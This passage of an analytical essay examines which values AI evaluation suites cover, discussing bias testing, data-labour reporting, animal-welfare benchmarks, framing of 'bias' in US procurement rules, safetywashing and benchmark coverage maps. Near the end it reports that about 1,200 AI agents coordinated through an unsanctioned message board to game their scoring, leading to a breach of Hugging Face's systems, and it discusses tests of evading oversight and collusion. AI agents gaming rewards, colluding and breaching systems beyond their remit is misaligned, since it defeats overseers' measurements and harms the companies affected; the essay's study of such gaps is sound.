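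The scores also rose in the latest quarter, from 0.32 to 1.09. This counts against the view that politics has driven bias off the agenda, but it isn't strong evidence of a recovery. The quarter contains only eleven models, and scores for sensitive content and privacy jumped at the same time. It may have contained more developers that publish long safety reports, such as OpenAI with GPT-5.

Poor measurement explains some of the neglect. A university researcher told Reuel and colleagues that bias is "very contextual" and that there are no evaluations for it. The second claim is too strong, since BBQ and many other tests exist. But Desai and colleagues found that bias tests often disagree, which gives developers some reason to doubt them.

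Commercial risk probably explains more. The same researcher said that companies focus on toxicity because toxic output damages their reputation, while bias is less closely tied to that risk. Scores for sensitive content have indeed fallen less since 2022 than scores for bias. Fear of embarrassment thus seems to make companies more likely to test for toxicity but less likely to report energy use. This is probably because a company can train a model to be less toxic and publish the improvement, whereas high energy use is embarrassing however carefully the company measures it.

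A narrower claim might still succeed, but it would need its own evidence. For example, BBQ doesn't test for caste bias. If Indian users or employees had wanted such a test but expected a developer to ignore them, its absence could be a nondecision.

### Data labour

People label the examples from which models learn, and read violent or abusive material so that companies can filter it out. Companies often outsource this work to poorly paid workers, some of whom suffer psychological harm. Only 15 of the 186 release reports (8.06%) mentioned these workers' conditions, and none did so in the second or third quarter of 2025. Reuel and colleagues found no third-party entries on these conditions.

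Undark's *Undone Science* illustrates this kind of gap with Avalon, a Pennsylvania town across the river from a plant that made coke for steelworks. Residents had complained about the plant's smoke since the early 1950s. The authorities ordered the plant to fix its pollution in 1980 and four more times after that, and a study found a higher risk of cancer in Avalon than elsewhere in the county. Yet nobody tracked residents' illnesses over time, so a mother who wondered whether the plant had contributed to her sons' autism had no way to find out.

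Undone science differs from a nondecision because officials can make decisions while the research remains undone, as they repeatedly did about pollution in Avalon. But missing research can protect a company from a decision, because people struggle to demand action on a harm they cannot demonstrate. A researcher who stops at "there was no workable measure" may therefore miss the most important question, which is why nobody paid to develop one.

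Reuel and colleagues attribute the lack of reporting on labour partly to a lack of reliable methods. Their appendix weakens this explanation, because it lists three established sets of standards for such work, including the Fairwork principles from the Oxford Internet Institute. A developer could state how many people it used, in which countries and at what pay. The field lacks an agreed way to turn these facts into a score. A benchmark also can't supply the facts, because a model's answers don't reveal what its labellers earned.

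The search criteria also help explain the absence of third-party entries. Reuel and colleagues looked for evaluations of particular models, mostly in peer-reviewed papers and leaderboards. Research on data workers usually examines a workplace or an occupation, so it wouldn't count, although Reuel and colleagues cite some of it.

Outsiders could do more without the developers' help. Undark reported that researchers surveyed residents of two industrial towns in France and found higher rates of asthma, diabetes and cancer than in the rest of the country. Researchers could similarly survey data workers about pay and stress, but they would struggle to link the answers to a particular model unless its developer disclosed its suppliers.

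Data workers clearly have grievances about their conditions, but it is less clear that they have asked for model reports to cover them. None of the ten interviewees was recruited as a data worker. One company employee called the subject "overlooked", and a non-profit employee wanted ways for people without technical training to "translate their experiences". These remarks are as consistent with simple inattention as with a nondecision.

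Legal risk might also keep companies quiet, since details about pay or trauma could help someone sue them. Reuel and colleagues recommend legal protection for companies that report in good faith, but no interviewee they quote says that fear of lawsuits prevented a report on labour, and one said that regulation was a reason to run evaluations. Without a case in which workers or staff wanted to raise the issue but held back, we can only suspect that it was suppressed.

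### How animal welfare became something to test

The history of animal welfare tests is unusually well documented. At a conference at Princeton in October 2023, some attendees became interested in how AI treats animals, and a colleague suggested building a benchmark. Volunteers started work several times but stopped because they lacked time or technical skill. In November 2024, the advocacy group now called Sentient Futures decided to pay Arturs Kaņepājs to finish the benchmark. The team produced AnimalHarmBench in about three months, with the equivalent of one full-time worker and a few hundred dollars of computing.

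The benchmark has more than 3,000 questions, some invented and some from Reddit. Other AI models judge whether each answer raises or lowers the risk of harm to animals. The team presented it at an academic conference in June 2025.

This looks much more like undone science than suppression. For a year nobody was paid to write the test, so no developer had to block it. The low cost also makes expense alone a poor excuse for a large company, though a volunteer might reasonably find three months of work too much.

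The team considered measuring speciesism, the practice of giving a being less moral weight because of its species, but measured the risk of harm instead. It made this choice partly because it thought AI companies and the public were unlikely to want models made less speciesist. This was the one clear case of an anticipated reaction. Like the school administrators in Springdale, the team gave up a demand because it expected a refusal. The subject still reached the agenda, because other researchers built a test of speciesism called SpeciEval.

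Sentient Futures then worked with Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), another group concerned with animals, on a second version. Sentient Futures' *AnimalHarmBench 2.0* argues that other kinds of feedback are especially unlikely to correct models' blind spots about animals. This is plausible because animals cannot complain to a developer or switch to a rival.

The second version, now called ANIMA, began with 26 questions and later grew to 115. An AI judge passes or fails each answer on whichever of 13 ethical dimensions apply, and the score is the average (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026, *Alignment midtraining for animals*). Brazilek and Tidmarsh also used the benchmark to compare training methods. A small model trained on documents linking AI with compassion scored 77%, against 40% for one trained on questions and answers. The advantage disappeared after further training on 5,000 unrelated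 examples. A developer that never tested for concern about animals could therefore remove that concern by accident without noticing.

ANIMA's scores are hard to interpret. *An empirical review of the Animal Harm Benchmark ANIMA* describes an experiment on Qwen3-32B, a model from Alibaba. The model should have scored near 0 when told to act as an "orthodox Cartesian dualist", who would regard animals as machines without minds, and near 1 when told to reject speciesism. The scores were in the right order but ran only from about 0.56 to 0.84. The ordinary model scored 0.79, although it often recommended using animals without mentioning their interests.

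*How can we increase consideration for animal welfare in AI* asks what a score of 30% on an animal welfare test would mean. It reports advice from an Anthropic employee that models should show moral uncertainty and avoid false certainty. So at least one person at a large developer had discussed how to design such a test.

### What AI travel agents booked

A model may express concern for animals and still act against their interests. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models with booking tools on 13 kinds of holiday request. In one, a user wants an authentic cultural spectacle in Seville. The seven options include a bullfight, a tour of a farm that breeds fighting bulls, and harmless choices such as a flamenco show.

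An agent that picked at random would avoid harmful options 65% of the time, and none of the models did better. Claude Opus 4.8 came closest with 64.7%, while GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 scored 19%.

These figures exaggerate the models' indifference to animals, because Brazilek and colleagues deliberately made a harmful option the best match for each request. A low score may mean that a model ignores animals, or only that it gives users what they ask for. Scores rose by an average of 48 percentage points when the models worked for an imaginary company that cared about "the people, animals, and places" a trip affects. The models could evidently take animals into account, but the test doesn't establish whether they should when nobody has asked.

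Models also did better on activities whose effects on animals had received more public attention. They avoided the harmful options 83% of the time when the request was about swimming with dolphins in Hawaii, but 1% of the time when it was about a marine park in Orlando. Across the 13 scenarios, the correlation between publicity and the models' scores was 0.58. The sample is small, but the result suggests that a value people rarely discuss may be missing from a model's behaviour as well as from its tests.

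Later tests include *HarvestBench* (2026), which measures whether AI agents will pay to avoid killing animals, and Faunalytics' *CompassionBench*, a public leaderboard built partly to pressure AI companies.

### Two words in the EU's code

While the team was building AnimalHarmBench, some of the same advocates were lobbying the drafters of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. They submitted comments and attended working groups over eight months. The final code mentions "non-human welfare".

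The code's mention of non-human welfare carries less legal weight than Brazilek and colleagues suggest when they write that the code identifies it as a systemic risk. The text on artificialintelligenceact.eu includes it, along with the environment and non-discrimination, among examples that companies must draw upon when they list possible risks. The code specifically names only four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A company that signs the code has to consider animals but may conclude that its model poses no systemic risk to them.

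The drafting process invited outsiders to propose risks, and animal welfare got onto the list within months. Outsiders usually can't propose additions to a developer's internal test suite, which may be part of what keeps animal welfare out. But adding animal welfare to a list is also much easier than changing what a model tells a farmer or a tourist.

The UK AI Security Institute publishes the benchmark on its *ANIMA* page, as part of a public collection that also includes the travel test. Anyone can run them, but no large developer appears to regularly include either in its release reports. A lack of tests can no longer explain this. Developers may doubt what the scores mean, see no demand from customers, or think that an assistant should book the bullfight if the user wants to go. Advocates can now challenge these reasons in public, which was hard to do before the tests existed.

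## Framing: how the name of a problem decides what is tested

A value can stay on the list of things to test while what the test measures changes. Suppose a contract requires a model to pass a test for "bias". The buyer may want a model that treats women and men alike, or one that treats Democrats and Republicans alike. The contract's wording would be the same, but the supplier would have to run different tests. Researchers who study politics and the media call the choice between such descriptions of a problem framing.

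### Selection and salience

In the best-known definition, from *Framing* (Entman, 1993), to frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient", meaning more noticeable, meaningful or memorable. A frame can define a problem, name its cause, pass moral judgement and recommend a remedy. American news during the Cold War often did all four by presenting foreign civil wars as a problem, blaming communist rebels, condemning them as atheistic aggressors, and recommending that the United States support the other side.

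Entman's main illustration is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One would certainly save 200. The other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. When the programmes were described by the number of lives saved, 72% chose the certain option. When the same programmes were described by the number of deaths, with 400 people certain to die under the first, only 22% chose that option.

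Chong and Druckman (2007), in *Framing Theory*, describe a person's attitude to something as a weighted sum:

attitude = Σ vᵢ × wᵢ

Here vᵢ is the person's rating of the thing on aspect i, and wᵢ is the weight the person gives that aspect. Suppose a buyer rates a model 80 out of 100 for equal treatment of social groups and 50 for political balance. If news about discrimination leads the buyer to put 80% of the weight on equal treatment and 20% on political balance, the overall rating is 74. If news about partisan chatbots leads the buyer to reverse those weights, the rating is 56, even though the buyer has learned nothing about the model in either case.

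Framing can look much like agenda control, and AURA Lab notes that scholars dispute the boundary between framing and the related idea of agenda-setting. For evaluation suites, a practical way to tell them apart is to check the list of tests. An agenda setter can remove "bias" from a suite or cut its weight to zero. If only the frame changes, "bias" stays in the suite with the same weight, but an unchanged model that used to pass may now fail.

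Entman also warns that finding a frame in a text does not prove that the frame influenced anyone, because readers bring their own ideas. To know whether a new frame mattered, researchers have to look at what people tested afterwards.

### "Bias" in an executive order

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), on 23 July 2025. It covers large language models that federal agencies buy, and it contains all four of Entman's elements. The order defines the problem as ideological bias that makes models inaccurate. It names "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI) as the main cause and condemns it as one of the most destructive ideologies. Its remedy is for agencies to buy only models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles".

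The principle of truth-seeking requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. Ideological neutrality requires them not to manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". It also bars developers from intentionally building in partisan judgements, unless a user asks for them or can readily see them.

Trump had reason to be concerned. The order's first example is a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's Founding Fathers when users asked for pictures. A government buyer has good reason to avoid a product that gets history wrong, whatever the buyer thinks of DEI. The order also applies only to the government's own purchases, on the grounds that the state should hesitate to regulate what private customers buy. In a Stanford study described by Harrison (2025), both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning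 slant in how popular models discussed contentious topics.

The order also retains a concern for equal treatment of social groups. Another of its examples, which a test of group bias could detect, is a model that refused to make pictures celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for people of other races.

But the order selects cases in which attempts at inclusion supposedly caused the unfairness, and omits those in which models repeat older stereotypes. This fits Entman's view that what a frame leaves out can matter as much as what it includes. The order even lists "unconscious bias" among the concepts that DEI brings into AI. BBQ tests for something similar, since a model can rely on stereotypes without anybody intending it. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) makes a sharper criticism, that the order defines political bias in a way that favours the government's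 position on disputed issues.

### From the order to the contract

The White House budget office, OMB, had to turn the principles into instructions for agencies. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) repeats the neutrality principle but leaves out "such as DEI". Agencies must ask each supplier for an acceptable use policy, a model, system or data card, guidance for users, and a way for users to report answers that break the principles.

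An agency may also ask for the results of the supplier's own bias tests. OMB mentions paired prompts on political topics, and benchmark scores for bias, honesty or accuracy on ambiguous and straightforward questions. BBQ divides its scenes into roughly these two types, so a supplier could probably submit a BBQ score to comply with an order against "woke AI". The guidance sets no pass mark and names no benchmark. It expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

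The government thus changed what "bias" meant but left the choice of tests largely to the sellers. In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) objects that companies can evaluate themselves and that agencies need to amend existing contracts only where practicable. She points to Grok, the model from Elon Musk's xAI. Agencies kept using it after her organisation and others had warned OMB that it repeated Holocaust-denial talking points. The model card for Grok 4.1 did not contain the word "bias".

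Another agency, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, wrote a standard contract clause. Its wording changed several times:

| Date | Document | Wording on bias |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Executive order | No "ideological dogmas such as DEI" |
| December 2025 | OMB guidance | No "ideological dogmas" |
| March 2026 | First GSA draft | DEI named again as an "ideological dogma" |
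| June 2026 | Revised GSA draft | Models "developed and monitored" under the principles |
| October 2026 | GSA clause in force | "Reasonable efforts" to prioritise accuracy and objectivity |

Under the March draft, suppliers that broke the principles could lose the contract and have to pay for the model's removal, according to Fox Rothschild's *What GSA’s New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026). The June draft kept the principles but added caps on liability, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

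Companies objected to the vagueness and the risk. Will (2026) names Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia among the critics in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group representing Microsoft and OpenAI, argued that models produce probable answers and cannot be perfectly accurate. It asked for a standard of "commercially reasonable efforts", according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026).

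The final clause comes close to that request and became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October. *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026) confirms that it includes changes industry groups sought. But the government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase the clause's critics find hard to interpret. In Will's *‘Hallelujah’* (2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, worries that officials could label any content they dislike "ideological". Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks the shorter clause leaves less room for such abuse than the drafts did.

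The Pentagon issued its own templates on 20 October. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that compliance is mandatory but that each part of the department can adapt the wording to its purchases. Two officials who buy the same model may therefore ask for different evidence that it is unbiased.

### How two developers measure political slant

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) introduced a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five questions, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. For example, the neutral question about the American border covers security, humanitarian concerns and the economy, while the charged conservative one describes immigration as an invasion.

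Another AI model, GPT-5 thinking, marks each answer from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased). It checks for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the tested model's own, covering one side only, and refusing to answer without good reason.

The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity did not score a perfect zero. Charged liberal questions moved the models further from objectivity than charged conservative ones did, which gives the government's concern some support. OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real conversations and estimated that fewer than one answer in 10,000 showed political bias. The figure is low partly because people rarely ask slanted political questions.

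Anthropic took a different approach in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025). Its test has 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. For example, a request to argue for Democratic healthcare policy is paired with a request to argue for the Republican alternative. A model scores well on even-handedness if it gives both sides similar depth, effort and strength of evidence. Separate scores record whether it mentions opposing views and whether it refuses to help.

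| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

The differences among the top four are too small to mean much. Anthropic also ran GPT-5 and Gemini without system prompts (standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) but used them for the other four models. It warns that these prompts can noticeably change the results.

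In both tests, the developer used one of its own models as the marker, and that model was also among those tested. Anthropic checked for favouritism by having GPT-5 mark a sample. The two markers agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human markers in a similar exercise. This shows that the models are consistent, but two models can agree because they share a slant.

Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the graders differed most on Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of answers when one sounded helpful but did not do what the user had asked.

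The two tests also treat disputed facts differently. OpenAI penalises one-sided coverage only where several "legitimate viewpoints" exist, so somebody has to decide which views are legitimate. Anthropic looks for similarly strong evidence on both sides, so a model could lose marks for being accurate when the evidence favours one side. The executive order requires both truth and neutrality but has no rule for when they conflict.

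A third measure gave less favorable results. According to 商傳媒, the *Washington Post* examined answers on about 29 sensitive issues and found that GPT-5.5 gave purely left-leaning arguments on nearly all of them. Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning views 43% of the time and both sides 47% of the time, and it never gave only right-leaning views. These are newer models, so the results do not contradict Anthropic's. But a model can help both sides equally when they ask for help and still lean left when someone asks it a plain question.

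Both developers focused on American politics, and neither scored how a model treats people from different social groups. A model could treat the parties evenly and still answer, without evidence, that John is stronger than Maria. BBQ tests for such stereotypes but would not detect a model that writes a much better speech for one party than for the other.

### What the dates can show

The order came out in July 2025, OpenAI's test on 9 October and Anthropic's on 13 November. Fortune (2025) linked Anthropic's announcement to the campaign against "woke AI". The order may have caused both tests, but the timing and the Fortune report don't prove it.

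The order cannot have started this work, because Anthropic had trained models to be even-handed since early 2024 and had reported on political bias with each new model since February 2025. It may still have affected when the company automated the test, how much it published or how prominently it announced the results.

Other explanations also fit this sequence of events. Both companies want users of all political views to trust their products. Automated marking had also made it practical to test thousands of answers, which Anthropic says would have taken too much labour to mark by hand. Better evidence would be an internal document that gives the reason, or a comparison with developers that have no hope of selling to the American government.

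The influence could also have run the other way. Anthropic published a test built on paired political prompts four weeks before OMB issued guidance that included an example of such prompts, though the timing doesn't prove that connection either.

### From "safety" to "security"

Governments also renamed the bodies that test AI. In February 2025 the British government turned its AI Safety Institute, founded in 2023, into the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute would prioritize serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and a new team would study criminal misuse with the interior ministry.

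Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said the institute's work would not change. But its original plans had included AI's effects on society, so the announcement at least narrowed the institute's declared purpose.

There is a good case for this focus. A public institute has limited staff, and few organisations outside government have the secret knowledge needed to test whether a model could help someone build a weapon. Testing for stereotypes does not require that knowledge, so universities can do it.

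The new name also does not cover everything the institute does. It went on to fund research on keeping advanced AI under human control, and its researchers studied how chatbots change people's political opinions. Its public library also includes BBQ and ANIMA, although that does not show that the institute runs them on new models.

The American change went further. In March 2025 Knight reported in *Wired* that NIST, the standards agency that housed the US AI Safety Institute, had rewritten its agreement with outside researchers. NIST removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it wanted, and added a priority on reducing "ideological bias". In June the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

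Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. He told the centre to concentrate on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. He also told it to assess foreign models and oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American companies.

Security testing began to cover a kind of political bias when the centre assessed foreign models. In September 2025 the centre published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It tested how easily attackers could hijack or misuse the models and how often the models repeated misleading narratives of the Chinese Communist Party. DeepSeek's models repeated these narratives about four times as often as the American models in the comparison.

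This is useful to a buyer, since China's safety standard requires models to avoid harming the national image. The same answer could therefore help a model pass in China and count against it in the United States. But a test of one government's narratives cannot show whether a model is politically neutral in general.

On the day Trump signed the order on "woke AI", his administration's AI Action Plan also recommended removing references to misinformation, DEI and climate change from NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. The framework, published in 2023, is a voluntary guide that helps organisations identify and measure the risks of their AI systems.

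How much such an edit would affect testing depends on which passages NIST treats as references to DEI. One passage of the framework says organisations should prioritise diversity, equity and inclusion in the workforce that manages AI risks. Another says they should evaluate fairness and bias and document the results. NIST could delete the workforce passage and keep the instruction to test for bias. Deleting both would remove a value from the list, which would be agenda control rather than framing.

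### What a "safety" score measures

Developers can also use the word "safety" for progress that they would have made anyway. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) called this "safetywashing" in a paper of that name. They collected many models' results on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, and combined them into a single capability score:

capability = Σ wₖ × zₖ

Here zₖ is the model's result on test k, rescaled so that tests are comparable. Principal component analysis sets the weights wₖ so that the score captures as much of the variation between models as possible. Ren and colleagues then checked how closely results on each safety benchmark correlated with this score.

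Scores on many safety benchmarks, including popular tests of moral knowledge and truthfulness, closely followed models' general capability. A developer can expect to do better on such tests just by training a larger model, and can advertise the result as a gain in safety.

Small choices about scoring can change what a benchmark measures. Suppose one model answers 60% of questions correctly and always states 60% confidence, while another answers 90% correctly and always states 90%. Each model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, so both have a calibration error of zero. The Brier score, another common measure, is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the result, which counts as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The weaker model scores 0.24 and the stronger one 0.09, where lower is better. The Brier score thus rewards the stronger model for answering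 more questions correctly, although its stated confidence is no more honest.

More capable models scored as less safe on tests of dangerous knowledge, because they knew more that could help someone build a weapon. The change from "safety" to "security" therefore tends to favour tests on which greater ability looks like a danger instead of an improvement.

Ren and colleagues found that most bias benchmarks were only weakly related to capability, which would make them good evidence of something other than capability. BBQ accuracy may be an exception, because it closely tracked scores on reasoning tests in later work by Desai and colleagues.

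A safety test still has some value when its scores correlate strongly with general capability. A model that gives fewer wrong answers about medicine is safer for patients, even if it improved only because it became more capable. But a buyer learns little from the test beyond what a general ranking would show, and a developer who worked on safety in particular gets no credit for it.

### Whether one frame crowds out another

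Critics often argue that warnings about human extinction from AI distract the public from harms it already causes. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines about catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits of AI. Reading about catastrophic risks made people more worried about them, but no less worried about immediate harms. Participants were more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophic risks to begin with.

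These experiments are good evidence against the idea that public concern is a fixed quantity that rival frames must divide, but weaker evidence about evaluation suites. They measured reactions to a few headlines, not the effect of years of coverage, and a person can worry about two problems more easily than an institute can test for both. The British government explicitly gave up a focus on bias when it adopted the security frame.

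The evidence from developers is mixed. Anthropic's system card of June 2026 covers both political even-handedness and BBQ, so one meaning of "bias" did not replace the other there. But an employee of one company told Reuel and colleagues that the company downplayed bias for political reasons.

A company can keep running the bias benchmark BBQ and still downplay bias, by moving the result to a less prominent page or not paying for a better test. Finding out whether work on political neutrality is taking resources from work on equal treatment would require comparing the staff time and money developers spend on each, and they rarely publish those figures.

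## How to detect a value that is missing from the tests

Outsiders can often see at least which tests a developer publishes. They can compare those tests with a list of values or risks in five steps:

1. Fix the suite. Write down which benchmarks it contains, in which versions, and who relies on the results. A model's launch announcement and its system card are different suites.
2. Choose a list that the suite's makers did not write, and choose it before reading the test items.
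3. Match each item to the entries on the list. Have two people match a sample separately to see how often they agree.
4. Compare the result with other suites, and with the same suite in earlier years.
5. Look for the cause of each gap. The four tests of grievance, feasible measure, barrier and comparable setting help to tell a nondecision from ordinary neglect.

Matching items to a list produces a coverage map, a count of how many items address each entry. Reading the items matters because a benchmark can test less than its title suggests. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a task called "Hindu Knowledge", which asks about the hierarchy of deities but not about the origins of spiritual texts.

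### A map of 194,955 questions

In August 2025, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues mapped six well-known benchmarks in *Bench-2-CoP*. They took five from the public reports of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google, and added Humanity's Last Exam, which none of those reports cited, to see whether a newer test did better. MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, and BBQ together supply 89% of the questions.

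The list came from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which names 13 capabilities (things a model can do) and nine tendencies (things it is inclined to do). Experts first labelled 597 questions by hand, and three language models labelled the same questions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose labels best matched the experts', then labelled the whole collection.

Prandi and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement that two labellers would reach by luck:

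κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa corrects for chance agreement, which is important for rare subjects. If two people each pick a random 2% of questions and label them "privacy", they will agree on about 96% of questions, but their kappa will be about zero. Gemini's kappa was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Entry on the EU list | Questions | Average share of a benchmark |
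|---|---|---|
| Hallucination (stating false information as fact) | 104,640 | 61.6% |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 | 17.2% |
| Unreliable performance | 36,258 | 31.2% |
| Manipulation, persuasion and deception | 642 | 0.9% |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 | 0.02% |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear knowledge | 17 | 0.004% |
| Autonomy | 5 | 0.002% |
| Evading human oversight | 0 | 0% |
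| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 | 0% |
| Autonomous AI development | 0 | 0% |
| Colluding with other AI systems | 0 | 0% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one question can test several things. Each benchmark counts equally in the average, whatever its size. Prandi and colleagues describe 61.6% and 31.2% as shares of the questions relevant to regulation, but dividing their counts by the total number of questions gives the same figures.

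These results depend heavily on which six benchmarks Prandi and colleagues picked. BBQ supplies about 96% of the questions on bias, so without it their number would fall from 56,249 to about 2,000. Prandi and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic also reported biosecurity tests from SecureBio, but left these out of the map. They also left out coding benchmarks, although some people would count coding skill as evidence about autonomous AI development. The 17 questions on weapons and the zero on AI development therefore partly reflect these omissions.

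The labels are sometimes applied too broadly. Most of the questions labeled as testing hallucination come from MMLU, because the judge counted ordinary factual questions. A model that gets one wrong may simply not know the answer. Most of the 813 questions labeled as testing misalignment with human values ask about ethical theories.

The judge labeled 1,852 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam as testing a tendency to use capabilities harmfully, and the same number as testing hallucination. Prandi and colleagues take this as a sign that harmful use is a high priority in the exam. But the exam consists of hard academic questions, so the judge more likely attached the two labels together without much regard for each question's content.

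The map becomes even less reliable when Prandi and colleagues group the entries into the code's four main risks. They report 88.2% coverage for harmful manipulation because they count hallucination and bias as components of it. Only 642 questions, or 0.3%, concern manipulation itself.

A correctly labelled question can also be a bad test, and a coverage map would still count it in full. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, had an AI agent inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agent reported major flaws in 42.2% of the safety and alignment tasks, compared with 13.2% in mathematics. About half of the problems it found in the safety tests were in how they grade answers.

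### What a zero can mean

The judge's good kappa is weak evidence that the zeros are correct. The experts' sample drew from each benchmark roughly in proportion to its size, so it probably contained few or no questions on rare subjects. Even if the experts found no question on evading oversight among their 597, the whole collection could contain nearly 1,000. The content of the benchmarks is better evidence, since exam questions and BBQ's scenes about stereotypes do not involve a model hiding its actions from a supervisor.

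This has ordinary causes. Most of the six benchmarks were made before developers let models do much on their own. Multiple-choice questions are also a poor way to find out whether a model would deceive the people in charge of it. Testers usually need to simulate a workplace where the model has something to hide and a chance to hide it.

Newer public tests have filled part of the gap. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) sorted 19 public benchmarks under the EU code's four main risks, which include loss of control, and tested 18 models on 1,188 items. Their loss-of-control category covers deception, power-seeking and misalignment in general, so a benchmark can fall under it without testing self-replication or autonomous AI development. They acknowledge that coverage is uneven across the four risks.

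Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that companies also have specialised, often confidential, evaluations done by outside organisations such as METR and Apollo Research. Leading developers call loss of control a serious risk, so the absence of public questions about it is weak evidence that they want to suppress the subject. They may keep such tests private to avoid leaks. However, confidential tests do not help a buyer compare two models, and Prandi and colleagues' narrower conclusion that the six public benchmarks could not by themselves show that a model complied with the EU's rules still holds.

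A gap can matter even if nobody intended it. The map showed no questions on collusion between AI systems. *Harder Than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) describes how, in July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents coordinated through an unsanctioned message board to game their scoring, which led to a breach of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The popular tests of 2025 provided no warning of this, though a collusion benchmark might not have predicted it either.

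### Mentioned, claimed or measured

Barres and colleagues examined how benchmarks are described in the papers that introduce them, whereas Prandi and colleagues counted questions. Barres and colleagues were interested in what makes work hard inside an organisation. After a merger, for example, an employee may need to work out when some colleagues' service officially began. The calculation is easy, but the necessary facts may be spread across a handbook, a merger agreement and several people, some of whom disagree or cannot share what they know.

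They identified six such features, including who has authority, who holds the information and whose interests conflict. A benchmark *mentions* a feature if its paper discusses that feature anywhere, even as a limitation. It *claims* the feature if the paper says that the tasks, environment or grading include it. It *measures* the feature if it reports a separate result for it.

| At least one of the six features | Prominent benchmarks (522) | Organisational or game-based benchmarks (523) |
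|---|---|---|
| Mentioned | 312 (60%) | 486 (93%) |
| Claimed | 118 (23%) | 402 (77%) |
| Measured | 81 (16%) | 300 (57%) |

The prominent benchmarks came from two public indexes, award-winning or specially selected conference papers, and the reports of five large developers. Barres and colleagues chose the other group because its papers looked likely to involve organisations or games, so its higher figures are expected. Still, they show that tests with these features exist but seldom become prominent. Organisational work is therefore rare in prominent benchmarks at least partly because people seldom adopt the tests that include it.

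The three levels also help in looking for causes. At least 194 prominent benchmarks mention one of the features without claiming any, so ignorance cannot explain those cases. Difficulty might, because a test is harder to run fairly when other people can change the situation, and researchers disagree about whether AI models can stand in for those people. The gap has also been shrinking. One of 49 prominent benchmarks from before 2023 claimed a feature, compared with 42 of 129 from 2026. Some of that rise reflects the indexes' growing preference for tests of AI agents, but the rise looks more like a young field catching up than like suppression.

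Barres and colleagues also used a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, to label the papers. They required a word-for-word quotation for every positive label and deleted labels whose quotation they could not find in the paper. This guards against invented claims but not missed ones. When they repeated the labelling for 40 benchmarks, 94% of the labels for claims were the same. This shows that the labelling was consistent, but they did not test its accuracy against experts, as Prandi and colleagues did. The labelling can also miss something that a benchmark's tasks contain if the paper doesn't describe it.

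Two of the four authors, Barres and Barton, work for Mercor, a company that recruits experts to help train and test AI models. Mercor could profit if developers decided they needed more realistic tests of office work. That is a good reason to ask why the list contains these six features and not others, though it does not make the counts wrong.

### Whose facts the questions contain

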